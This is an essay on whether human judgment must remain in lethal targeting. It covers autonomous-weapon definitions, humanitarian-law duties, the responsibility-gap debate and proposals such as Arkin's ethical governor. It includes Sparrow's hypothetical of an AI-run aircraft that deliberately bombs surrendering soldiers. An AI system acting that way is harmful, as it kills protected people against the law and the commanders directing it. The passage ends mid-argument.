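# Why scholars want human judgment kept in war, and why they disagree about what that requires

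## What it means to require human judgment in war

Human judgment in war is a person's own assessment of whether a use of force is lawful and right. For most of history nobody had to demand it, because nearly every weapon (the land mine is the obvious exception) struck where someone aimed it. Engineers have since built weapons that find and strike targets by themselves, and many philosophers, lawyers and scholars of war now argue that a person must still make that assessment. Governments have debated the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Almost all of them endorse some wording that calls for human judgment, but they disagree about what it obliges a commander to do.

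### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, uses nearly the same definition. So does *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. The characterization that CCW experts agreed on in September 2026, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), has the same core.

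In an autonomous weapon, a sensor measures something in the environment, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software or a fuse compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalized description of the kind of thing to hit, and a match triggers the strike. This mechanism can be quite simple and does not need artificial intelligence, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes them. Neither definition covers a missile that steers itself to a target someone has already picked. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions but leave the formal decision to a person.

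*Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, describes attacks in which planners do not set a specific time or place for the use of force, and no human evaluates the sensor data before the weapon acts on it.

Writers usually describe the human's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits until a person chooses or approves the target. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it runs on the instructions it had at launch. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew finer lines, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, set out a lightly edited version of his scale:

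1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and strikes, and a human supervisor can abort.
5. A program selects and strikes on the basis of goals that humans set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The phrase "in the loop" covers the top three levels, so it applies both to an officer who compares candidate targets for an hour and to one who clicks "approve" every few seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini distrust level 3 because a person whose whole job is to accept or reject a machine's proposal is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A weapon under human supervision can still be autonomous, as is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which shoots down incoming missiles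 while its crew stands ready to shut it off.

### The steps of an attack, and the law

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, whose names vary between services. Staff officers plan the attack, deciding what to destroy, with which weapon, in what area and under what limits. Someone finds a possible target, and someone checks whether it is the intended one. A person with authority decides whether to strike. If they approve, the weapon strikes. Analysts then assess the damage, including any harm to civilians, and whether to strike again.

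With a rifle or a laser-guided bomb, a person decides to strike a particular target after it has been found and identified. With an autonomous weapon, the last necessary human decision is to activate it, before it has found or identified a target. The word "select" obscures much of this process. One expanded definition in Security Praxis' *Under the rule of laws* lists the steps as "search for, detect, identify, track, select".

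Software can also enter before the decision to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support systems within the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software assembles information about the situation and ranks the options, and then the officer chooses. A human may therefore decide on every strike and still be judging from material that a machine selected.

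International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, attaches duties to these steps. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilian objects, soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, including calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

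Whether something is a military objective can change by the hour. A tank is one by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes the case of a civilian bus, which becomes a military objective by use while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. A target profile can describe the shape of a bus, but it is much harder to write one that describes the bus's current use.

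### Judgment, control and responsibility

People in this debate often say "control" when they mean judgment, or "judgment" when they mean responsibility. Human control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop what a weapon does. A commander who weighs the evidence carefully and then fires an unguided rocket has exercised judgment, but has no control over the rocket once it is in the air. An operator who can stop any of twenty drones, but can't see what they are about to hit, has some control but nothing to base a judgment on. Responsibility means being answerable for what happened, and it can exist without either judgment or control. A state, for example, can owe reparation for a strike that none of its officials judged or could have stopped.

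A contributor to the ICRC's blog, writing after a 2018 roundtable and not on the organization's behalf, argued that because humans write the software in an autonomous weapon, the software is itself a means of human control, even when no one is watching. On this account, the choice is between a human decision made live and a human decision process fixed earlier in code. The contributor added that if dignity or public conscience demands that a person take part, states should recognize that as a separate requirement and stop calling it control.

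This is a useful correction about control, but it helps much less with judgment. A programmer who wrote a radar profile three years before a war assessed a class of signals but could not have assessed the place, the hour or the people standing nearby.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, rely on control alone to provide a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible, and ensure that moral agents, not machines, take decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. Much of the argument over "meaningful human control", the phrase most critics of autonomous weapons prefer, arises because people use "control" to cover so many requirements.

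### Two hours, one radar

Requiring human judgment in war means deciding whose judgment counts, what that person must judge, when, and with how much information. The answers can vary independently, so two governments can endorse the same wording and mean quite different things by it.

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The Harpy NG, for example, can patrol a preset area for several hours. Suppose a commander draws a box on the map, sets such a munition to strike any enemy radar it detects there, and launches it on a two-hour patrol. Before the launch, the commander checks that enemy air-defense units are operating in the box and that the morning's reconnaissance found no civilians there. Ninety minutes after launch, the munition detects a signal that matches its target profile. It dives, destroys a radar and kills the two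 soldiers operating it.

The commander judged the area, the period and the type of target, but no one judged this particular strike. Nobody knew beforehand which radar it would hit, exactly where the radar would be or who would be next to it.

If the requirement is that a person must decide to use the weapon and set its limits, the commander met it. The commander probably satisfied American policy too, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and fixes no single level. The US Department of Defense would still class the munition as autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the CCW expert group made the same distinction in 2026, saying that when people name only a class of targets, the system itself selects the target. A new American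 weapon of this kind would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials would also exercise judgment, but about the weapon and its intended uses, years before anyone knew about this radar. If the commander had sent the munition against one known radar, the department would regard that use as semi-autonomous.

The ICRC goes further and says that whoever activates the weapon must assess in advance every strike it might carry out, anywhere in the box and at any time in the two hours, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Radars are about the easiest case. They are military objectives by nature, so a radar that is a lawful target at launch will very likely still be one ninety minutes later, which cannot be assumed of the bus. Proportionality is harder to assess because it depends on who is near the radar when the munition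 dives, and a family fleeing by car could have stopped there eighty minutes after launch. A commander can plausibly make the assessment over empty desert, but it is difficult to see how they could with a town inside the box. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and therefore about whether the commander judged in time. The ICRC dates the attack from the munition's activation, partly on the ground that humans must make the legal assessment and that activation is the last point at which they can. A lawyer who accepts that humans must make the assessment, but thinks the law requires it close to the strike, could conclude instead that the munition is unlawful because it allows no assessment then.

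If the weapon had a radio link that let an operator abort the dive, the human would be on the loop, and a requirement of human control might be met. Whether anyone exercises judgment depends on what the operator sees. An operator with a live picture of the site and half a minute to look at it could make a real assessment, which would not be possible from a symbol on a map. The link also matters for precautions, since without it nobody can call the strike off. The ICRC holds that the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene and spare civilians, if using it is feasible.

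On the strictest reading, a person must judge each target before the weapon strikes it, so the two-hour search does not meet the requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to this view. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons, with exceptions only where states agree on them. They would reject a search like this one unless its area and duration were limited enough for every targeting decision to be traced to a human, but they do not say how many minutes would be short enough. Turkey's delegate took nearly the opposite position at the 2026 session, saying, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

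### What better machines would and would not answer

Critics of the radar strike may also differ over what would change their minds. A contingent objection would no longer apply if machines performed well enough. For example, a worry that the munition will mistake an airport's radar for a military one would be resolved if trials showed that it makes this mistake less often than human crews do. A principled objection would hold even if machines made fewer errors than people. Someone might argue that the two soldiers at the radar were owed a person's consideration before they died, which a machine cannot provide however few errors it makes.

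Most of the familiar complaints can be sorted this way, though some don't fit neatly. Amoroso and Tamburrini find four in a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns doubted that machines could comply with IHL. As Amoroso and Tamburrini summarize it, this complaint is contingent, because it concerns abilities that no robot was likely to have in the near future. The complaint that machine killing is an affront to human dignity is principled. The complaint about responsibility could be either, because better machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths but would not settle who answers for the rest. Heyns also feared that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and too fast for people to manage. Greater accuracy would not prevent this, and a more capable weapon might make it worse, but his fear depends on a forecast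 about how states will behave, which could be wrong.

The ICRC maintains that deciding who is a combatant, or what is a military objective, calls for assessments that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". This could be a claim about what sensors and software can do, which engineers may one day prove wrong, or a claim that only an accountable person can make a legal determination, which better sensors would not affect. The ICRC's paper supports both readings. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, which sounds like an estimate, but it also holds that humans cannot delegate these legal determinations to machine processes at all.

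Contingent objections support testing, and perhaps a ban until machines pass the tests, while principled objections support a permanent rule. Defenders of a permanent rule need to acknowledge that if machines do become more accurate than soldiers, keeping the decision with a person will mean that some civilians die who would have survived if a machine had decided.

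## The argument from responsibility, 2004 to 2026

The worry that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause began with machines that had little to do with war. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote mostly about a Mars rover, an office elevator, a cancer-screening program and a robot dog. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. The rule assumes that responsibility requires control, and that to have control a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.

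This rule is hard to apply to machines that learn. Suppose the rover photographs each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses those records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator didn't send it there, and although the programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, the rover chose its route using what it had recorded on Mars. The elevator is a harder case because it learns by trial and error while carrying passengers, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. If it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, the manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

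Matthias called this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should be answerable but no one fairly can be. He thought it was unrealistic to give up learning machines and wanted a new way for morality and law to deal with them.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war and reached the conclusion that Matthias had avoided. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine has the facts right and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom anyone could charge here, and argues roughly as follows:

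1. People can fight a war justly only if someone is answerable for each death in it.
2. Programmers cannot fairly answer for the choices of a weapon that learns, because they can neither predict nor control them.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly answer for those choices either, because orders influence such a weapon without determining what it attacks.
4. The weapon cannot answer for itself, because nobody can punish it.
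5. So no one is answerable for the deaths it causes, and it would be wrong to use it.

Sparrow argues that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, partly as a matter of respect. Killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. Sparrow also gives a practical reason, which is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the people responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible, and thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

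The case against holding the commander responsible is less straightforward. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the people it kills even when shells land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, which makes them more than unpredictable. If the weapon really is choosing, punishing the officer means punishing them for a decision the weapon made.

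Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adult who gave the order does not fully control what happens, yet the child does not understand enough to be punished fairly. This problem remains even when the child is reliable, and a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects sophisticated weapons to reach the same position between tool and person, and to stay there for the foreseeable future. A machine that could suffer, and so be punished, would be a moral person. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare nobody, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

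Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, disputes the argument but explains that its proponents think autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, regardless of contingent worries such as proliferation or abuse by states. The argument covers fewer weapons than this might suggest, because Sparrow aims it at machines that learn from experience and act on something like beliefs and values of their own. He says that the "fire and forget" weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He would probably also group the radar-hunting munition from the previous section with artillery, because its target profile is fixed, although almost anyone would call it an autonomous weapon.

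### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Engineers already build things that sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a bridge. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, and everyone did their job, no one is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

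Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be. For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would set the level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it allows for. Any of them who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If none of them failed, the weapon could still cause some deaths for which no one was to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept this even of a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants.

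Unlike a bridge, which serves the people who cross it, an autonomous weapon removes danger from one country's soldiers and leaves the other country's civilians exposed to a risk they never agreed to. To show that this could be fair, Simpson and Müller consider a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. Halving everyone's risk would reduce the deaths to 20. A second policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only about 11 people would die, but a million people would be five times less safe for the benefit of the rest, and anyone who isn't a fairly strict utilitarian will object. A third policy would remove the risk entirely for 10 million people and halve it for the other 10 million. About ten people would die, and although the benefit would be unequal,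 nobody would be worse off than before.

Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like this last policy. They would permit the weapons only if a force that includes them puts enemy civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force does, and keeps that risk as low as technology can make it.

This deals well with malfunctions, but it turns an objection of principle into one that depends on whether anyone can measure r2. Testers can estimate an error rate for a weapon whose software stays the same. But the estimate may no longer hold if the weapon keeps learning after the tests or the enemy finds new ways to fool it.

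Scholars also disagree about whether a learning machine's choice is more like weather or more like a deed, which no measurement would settle. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering the rover by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm, society bears the loss. But he sees a responsibility gap when a learning rover drives into a hole, and that distinction depends on how far the rover's choice resembles the storm. Simpson and Müller treat most of what autonomous weapons would do as something people can plan for, like weather. In Sparrow's example, a bomber kills soldiers even though it has recognized that they are surrendering, which looks much more like a deed.

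### What the commander controls

Simpson and Müller have a separate reply for machines like Sparrow's bomber, which uses his own comparison with child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Adults who give weapons to those who lack the competence to use them are at least negligent, like someone who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home. Since the child's partial autonomy does not excuse the adult, they argue, a weapon's partial autonomy should not excuse the officer who sends it.

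This is probably the most damaging reply to Sparrow, but it works best when the harm was foreseeable. Simpson and Müller accept that a gap can exist outside war. Their example is the 1993 murder of a British toddler by two ten-year-old boys, whose parents, they suppose, could not reasonably have foreseen it. A weapon that passed every test and then did something no one had thought to test for might resemble those boys more than Kony's soldiers.

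Other philosophers reply that commanders control the risk even when they do not control the result. The commander who sent the munition on its two-hour patrol did not control which radar it would hit, but no radar would have been hit without the order, which exposed everyone in the box to a weapon that might strike. The commander can therefore be asked to justify that exposure, even if the munition does something the commander never wanted. If its errors were foreseeable, as they usually would be after proper testing, the commander cannot plead ignorance either. Seumas Miller takes a compatible view of weapons that learn, arguing that their unpredictability does not necessarily rule out using them under some restricted conditions.

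A commander can be answerable for a risk without being guilty of a killing, though. Sparrow wants the relatives to learn who was responsible and what their reasons were, and a commander who explains why the risk seemed worth taking can give them that. But Sparrow also wants someone to try for the war crime. A commander who sent a well-tested weapon in good faith did not commit the crime that a human pilot would have committed by bombing the column, even if the commander must answer for the risk. The two sides of this debate may therefore mean different things by responsibility. Oimann and Tollon argue that the dispute corresponds to much older ones about what responsibility is, and that researchers often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about it unstated.

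### Punishing the machine, or volunteering to answer for it

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, is one of the few works to challenge Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a machine. It describes future military robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong action and its seriousness, and leads the robot to revise how it judges such actions. Blame from the right people would trigger this state, but the robot would feel no pain. The essay also cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly operated by researchers, refused to admit that participants had won a game. Afterwards, 65% of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while none would have held a vending machine accountable.

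People get angry with robots, but that doesn't establish that the robots deserve it. Whether correcting a robot would count as punishment depends on what punishment is for. If the purpose is to prevent a repetition, changing the machine's behavior might be enough. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, in which case a robot built without the capacity to feel pain could not be punished. A widow who wanted someone punished for her husband's death would be unlikely to accept a software update as punishment.

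In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens proposed a simpler way to fill the gap. Someone of sufficiently high standing would accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. Sparrow had objected that it would be unfair to blame an officer for what a machine chose. Consent weakens this objection, since a person who knowingly accepted the risk has less reason to complain when something goes wrong.

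Later defenders of advance acceptance set stricter conditions. They require the people who design, develop or deploy the weapon to accept blame as a judgment on their own character, and not just as holders of an office. These people must also have had a real part in what happened, so a general cannot take the blame because of rank alone. Even then, these philosophers would allow the risk only with weapons meant to disable equipment or incapacitate people, not with weapons meant to kill.

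Advance acceptance is more convincing for some kinds of responsibility than for others. I can promise to pay your fine, but a promise can't make me guilty of your crime. Similarly, the volunteer can owe the victims an explanation, an apology and compensation, but it is much less clear that the volunteer deserves to be punished as a murderer would be. Armies would also have to make sure that the acceptance was voluntary, which is hard when refusing an order can end a career.

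### Blame, crime and reparation

Distinguishing moral responsibility, criminal liability and state responsibility clears up much of the confusion. Sparrow's argument applies most directly to moral responsibility, which makes someone a fit target for blame or praise. Even here, a responsibility gap would affect blame for the particular death, but people would still be answerable for sending the weapon.

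Criminal liability is narrower, because convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. A programmer who sets a weapon to attack civilians is guilty, as is a commander who launches it for that purpose, and the weapon's autonomy is not a defense for either of them. The hard cases are those in which nobody intended the harm and nobody was careless, but many of these would not be crimes if people had done the killing, either. When a human crew honestly mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, there may be no one to convict. A gap in criminal liability exists only where a human in the machine's place would have been guilty, as with the surrendering column.

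IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* criticizes philosophers for neglecting the law here, since courts have long dealt with people who direct others to commit wrongs. It cites the legal scholar Neha Jain, who has examined doctrines that might fill the gap. One candidate is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit and that they failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits awkwardly because a machine without intentions commits no crime, so on the usual view there is no crime for which the superior could be liable. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023) also considers whether commanders could exercise effective control over subordinates that are not human. They would not have trained the weapon as they train their soldiers, and engineers they never met would have shaped much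 of its behavior.

A gap in individual responsibility would leave state responsibility almost unchanged, since a state can be responsible even if no official is guilty. Reparation from the state matters greatly to a family that needs money or an acknowledgment, but it would not satisfy those who, like the judges at Nuremberg, think international law can be enforced only by punishing individuals.

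### A person who knows the risk

If Sparrow is right that every death in war needs someone answerable for it, then before each use of a weapon, a particular person would have to know how often it makes mistakes, under what conditions testers measured this, and who is likely to be in the area. That person would also need the authority to refuse, and would have to accept the risk. Some philosophers include a similar idea, the "tracing" condition, in their definition of meaningful human control. Being answerable would not require approving each strike. The commander of the two-hour patrol could qualify, although no one judged the strike that killed the two soldiers. The same commander probably could not qualify if the munition rewrote its own target profile in flight, unless someone could say beforehand how far the profile might drift.

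Sparrow thinks that human approval of every strike would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but doubts that the practice would last. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link between weapon and operator, and a force that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees the same pressure in American fears that China will use AI to make decisions faster than people can react. Filler's main worry is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment. If so, showing that the responsibility gap is an illusion would hardly matter, because officers who believed in it would still have an excuse. Requiring a named person to accept the risk beforehand would take much of that excuse away.

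Having a person approve each strike may not be enough to make that person responsible for it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows nearby objects as icons that software has already sorted into friend and foe. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the software for the most important fact, whether an object is an enemy. Sparrow asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the software was wrong. An officer who approves targets from a decision-support system is in much the same position. Unless the officer knows how the system finds its targets and how often it is wrong, the approval mainly determines who will be blamed when the system fails, as operators of some weapons already have been.

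## The argument that the laws of war need a human judge, 2007 to 2026

An officer who accepts the risk of a strike beforehand gives the victims' relatives someone to hold to account, but may still have left the legal assessment to a machine. Since 2007, critics of autonomous weapons have argued that only people can apply the rules of distinction and proportionality, for two different reasons. Some think machines would apply the rules badly. Others think the rules are addressed to people, so a person must apply them even if a machine would be right more often. Asaro (2012) makes the fullest case for the second view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, arguing that any automated process needs human review before it uses lethal force, even if it is measurably better than people. Many writers do not distinguish the two views, although only the first depends on how well machines apply the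 rules.

### The toy guns

Noel Sharkey began warning about armed robots in the press in 2007 and developed the argument in academic papers over the next few years. He argued that a robot's sensors could not tell soldiers from civilians in a crowded street, and that better cameras alone would not fix this. To program a robot to tell them apart, someone has to define a civilian, and the main treaty defines civilians largely as people who are not combatants. A robot would also need enough common sense to work out why somebody is running, or carrying a rifle.

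Human Rights Watch (2012) took up these doubts in *Losing Humanity*, a report that asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. In its best-known example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine might mistake them for two armed people and a third charging toward it.

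Human Rights Watch said that these weapons would "inherently lack human qualities" that protect civilians. "Inherently" suggests a permanent limit, but the toy-gun example is about recognition. Software that identified the toys and correctly interpreted the shouting would pass this test without feeling anything for the mother. Compassion matters more when a soldier understands what is happening and refuses an order to fire on a crowd.

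### A rocket launcher behind an apartment block

Proportionality is harder for machines than distinction. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands behind an apartment block where twelve people live. The commander's staff expect all twelve to be at home at three in the morning, and about four of them at two in the afternoon. The bomb they are considering would give each person at home a one in four chance of dying. On average, a night attack would kill three civilians and an afternoon attack one. If they leave the launcher alone, the staff expect it to shell a supply depot for another two days and kill about six soldiers.

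These figures are all estimates, and after enough attacks someone could check how often such estimates were wrong. Software may well produce better ones than a tired staff officer. The estimates must also include indirect harm. The ICRC holds that if the blast would cut the power to a clinic, the commander must count the patients who would foreseeably die, no matter how far away they are or how long it takes.

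Commanders can make some choices from estimates alone. If waiting until the afternoon has little downside and reduces the expected deaths from three to one, the commander should wait. Sharkey called this kind of problem, how to choose and aim a weapon to limit harm, the easy part of proportionality.

The hard part is deciding whether one dead civilian would be excessive in relation to one destroyed launcher, because the law doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Military advantage is more than the number of soldiers saved, and even if it weren't, no treaty sets how many soldiers' lives would justify a civilian's death. Two conscientious commanders could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to strike, and nothing they observed afterwards would show which of them was right.

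A commander could set the answer in advance, for example by telling a weapon to strike any launcher if the software expects no more than one civilian death. The software would then only compare its estimate with that limit. Whoever chose the limit would already have weighed civilian deaths against the value of destroying a launcher, but only for launchers in general. That value changes during a war, as the ICRC notes of identical targets generally. If the army empties its depot that evening, the launcher has nothing left to shell, and a limit that was defensible in the morning would allow a civilian death for almost no military gain.

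Distinction also involves some weighing. Whether the object is a launcher is a question of fact, but someone has to judge if 90% confidence is enough to bomb it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### What Arkin's soldiers show

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought critics were comparing machines with an idealized soldier. In a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke rules drawn from IHL and the mission's orders. Because a robot would not need to protect itself, it could also hold its fire and risk destruction where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin expected such robots to behave better than people do, though not perfectly.

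His evidence about people came largely from a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that US Army mental health researchers carried out in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About one in ten admitted to mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to admit to mistreating noncombatants.

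These figures are disturbing, and anyone who defends human judgment has to account for them. They support Arkin's view that anger and loyalty wear down restraint, but they are much weaker evidence about targeting. The researchers asked about attitudes and about abuse by troops on the ground, and an armed drone would not replace a patrol that raids houses. They did not measure how often troops shot the wrong person, so the survey provides no human error rate to compare with a machine's. They did not study machines either. Troops probably underreported what they had done, which would strengthen Arkin's complaint about soldiers but not his forecast about robots.

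Asaro also replies that soldiers who operate a weapon by remote control are out of danger, so armies can remove much of the fear without automating the decision. He adds that if software ever became better than people at telling combatants from civilians, it could advise a person instead of replacing one.

The second reply assumes that a person with good advice does at least as well as the software alone. Suppose the software wrongly proposes 10 strikes in every 1,000, and its human reviewer stops eight of them. If the reviewer also orders 12 wrongful strikes that the software had advised against, there will be 14 wrongful strikes instead of 10. Asaro would still want the reviewer there, but he would be relying on the second claim, that the decision belongs to a person, rather than on a reduction in mistakes.

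### The lawyers' replies

Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar and former US Air Force lawyer, answered Human Rights Watch in a 2013 article subtitled *A Reply to the Critics*. He thought the organization had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could ever aim it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian may still be lawful in the deep ocean or an empty desert, where there are no civilians. A commander who used the same weapon in a town could be committing a crime, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

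On proportionality, Schmitt pointed out that armed forces already had a standard procedure for estimating harm to civilians. Officers could set a limit on that harm for each kind of target and change it as the battle developed. He accepted that a commander would have to choose a different weapon if doing so would spare more civilians without losing any military advantage.

Schmitt was right that the weapons are not unlawful everywhere. But in his answer on proportionality, the officers who set the limits, not the machine, still do the weighing, as in the launcher example, though they do it earlier and for a whole class of targets. He and the critics therefore disagree about how old and how general an assessment can be and still count as a human one.

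The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2012 policy brief and again at greater length in 2013. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious place for a treaty to draw a line, and they thought a ban might be unethical if the weapons turned out to spare civilians. They preferred to have the United States lead in developing standards. They found it hard to discuss the objection that a machine should never replace a moral agent because, in a passage Asaro quotes, "it stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not".

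Asaro replied that if every step toward an unacceptable result looks harmless, that is a reason to draw a line somewhere. He also denied that the weapons were inevitable. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions had not eliminated them, but had made them less profitable to sell and costlier to use. The lawyers may still be right that any line would be somewhat arbitrary, but much of the law draws arbitrary lines, such as speed limits.

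### What has changed since 2012

Many early statements about what machines cannot do are now out of date. Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, said in 2011 that programming a machine to apply IHL "may well prove impossible". A year later, Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could make a legal judgment by considering incompatible points of view. Language models now routinely set out both sides of a legal dispute. Models that interpret images can describe what the people in a picture appear to be doing, and a good one would probably recognize the toy guns.

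Machines may be able to assess even the hard part of proportionality. The usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided. If a model learned to predict experienced commanders' decisions as well as they predict one another's, it would be odd to say that the model could not perform the task, whether or not it should.

None of this gives an error rate for war. To get one, testers would have to show machines and human crews the same sensor data from scenes where the testers know the truth. Those scenes would have to include smoke, jamming, surrendering soldiers and an enemy using deception. The ICRC still maintains that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret an ambiguous gesture of surrender, but it cites a 2015 article by Sparrow for this and offers no trials of current systems. The ICRC is more persuasive about deception. Enemies hack software and feed false signals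 to sensors, which happens much less in peacetime, so a model's success elsewhere may not carry over to a battlefield.

Wartime use doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, and other reports of civilian casualties. These reports don't show whether the software made the strikes more or less accurate, because we don't know how staff officers would have done with the same intelligence. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI flatly contradict Arkin's hopes, saying that such technologies "often increase risks" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. That may be true, but showing it would also require a comparison with how people would have done without the software.

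For now, the claim that machines apply the law worse than people do is plausible for recognizing surrender and for judging whether civilians are taking part in the fighting. It is much less plausible for recognizing a warship, and unproven for most tasks in between.

### A law addressed to people

Asaro's main argument, which does not depend on any of these tests, begins with a hard legal case, the civilian who joins in the fighting and can therefore be attacked while doing so. ICRC guidance from 2009, which Asaro quotes at length, gives three conditions for treating a civilian this way. The civilian's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. And it must be designed to help one side at the expense of the other. A man who shoots a soldier to stop him from murdering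 a neighbor may meet the first two and fail the third.

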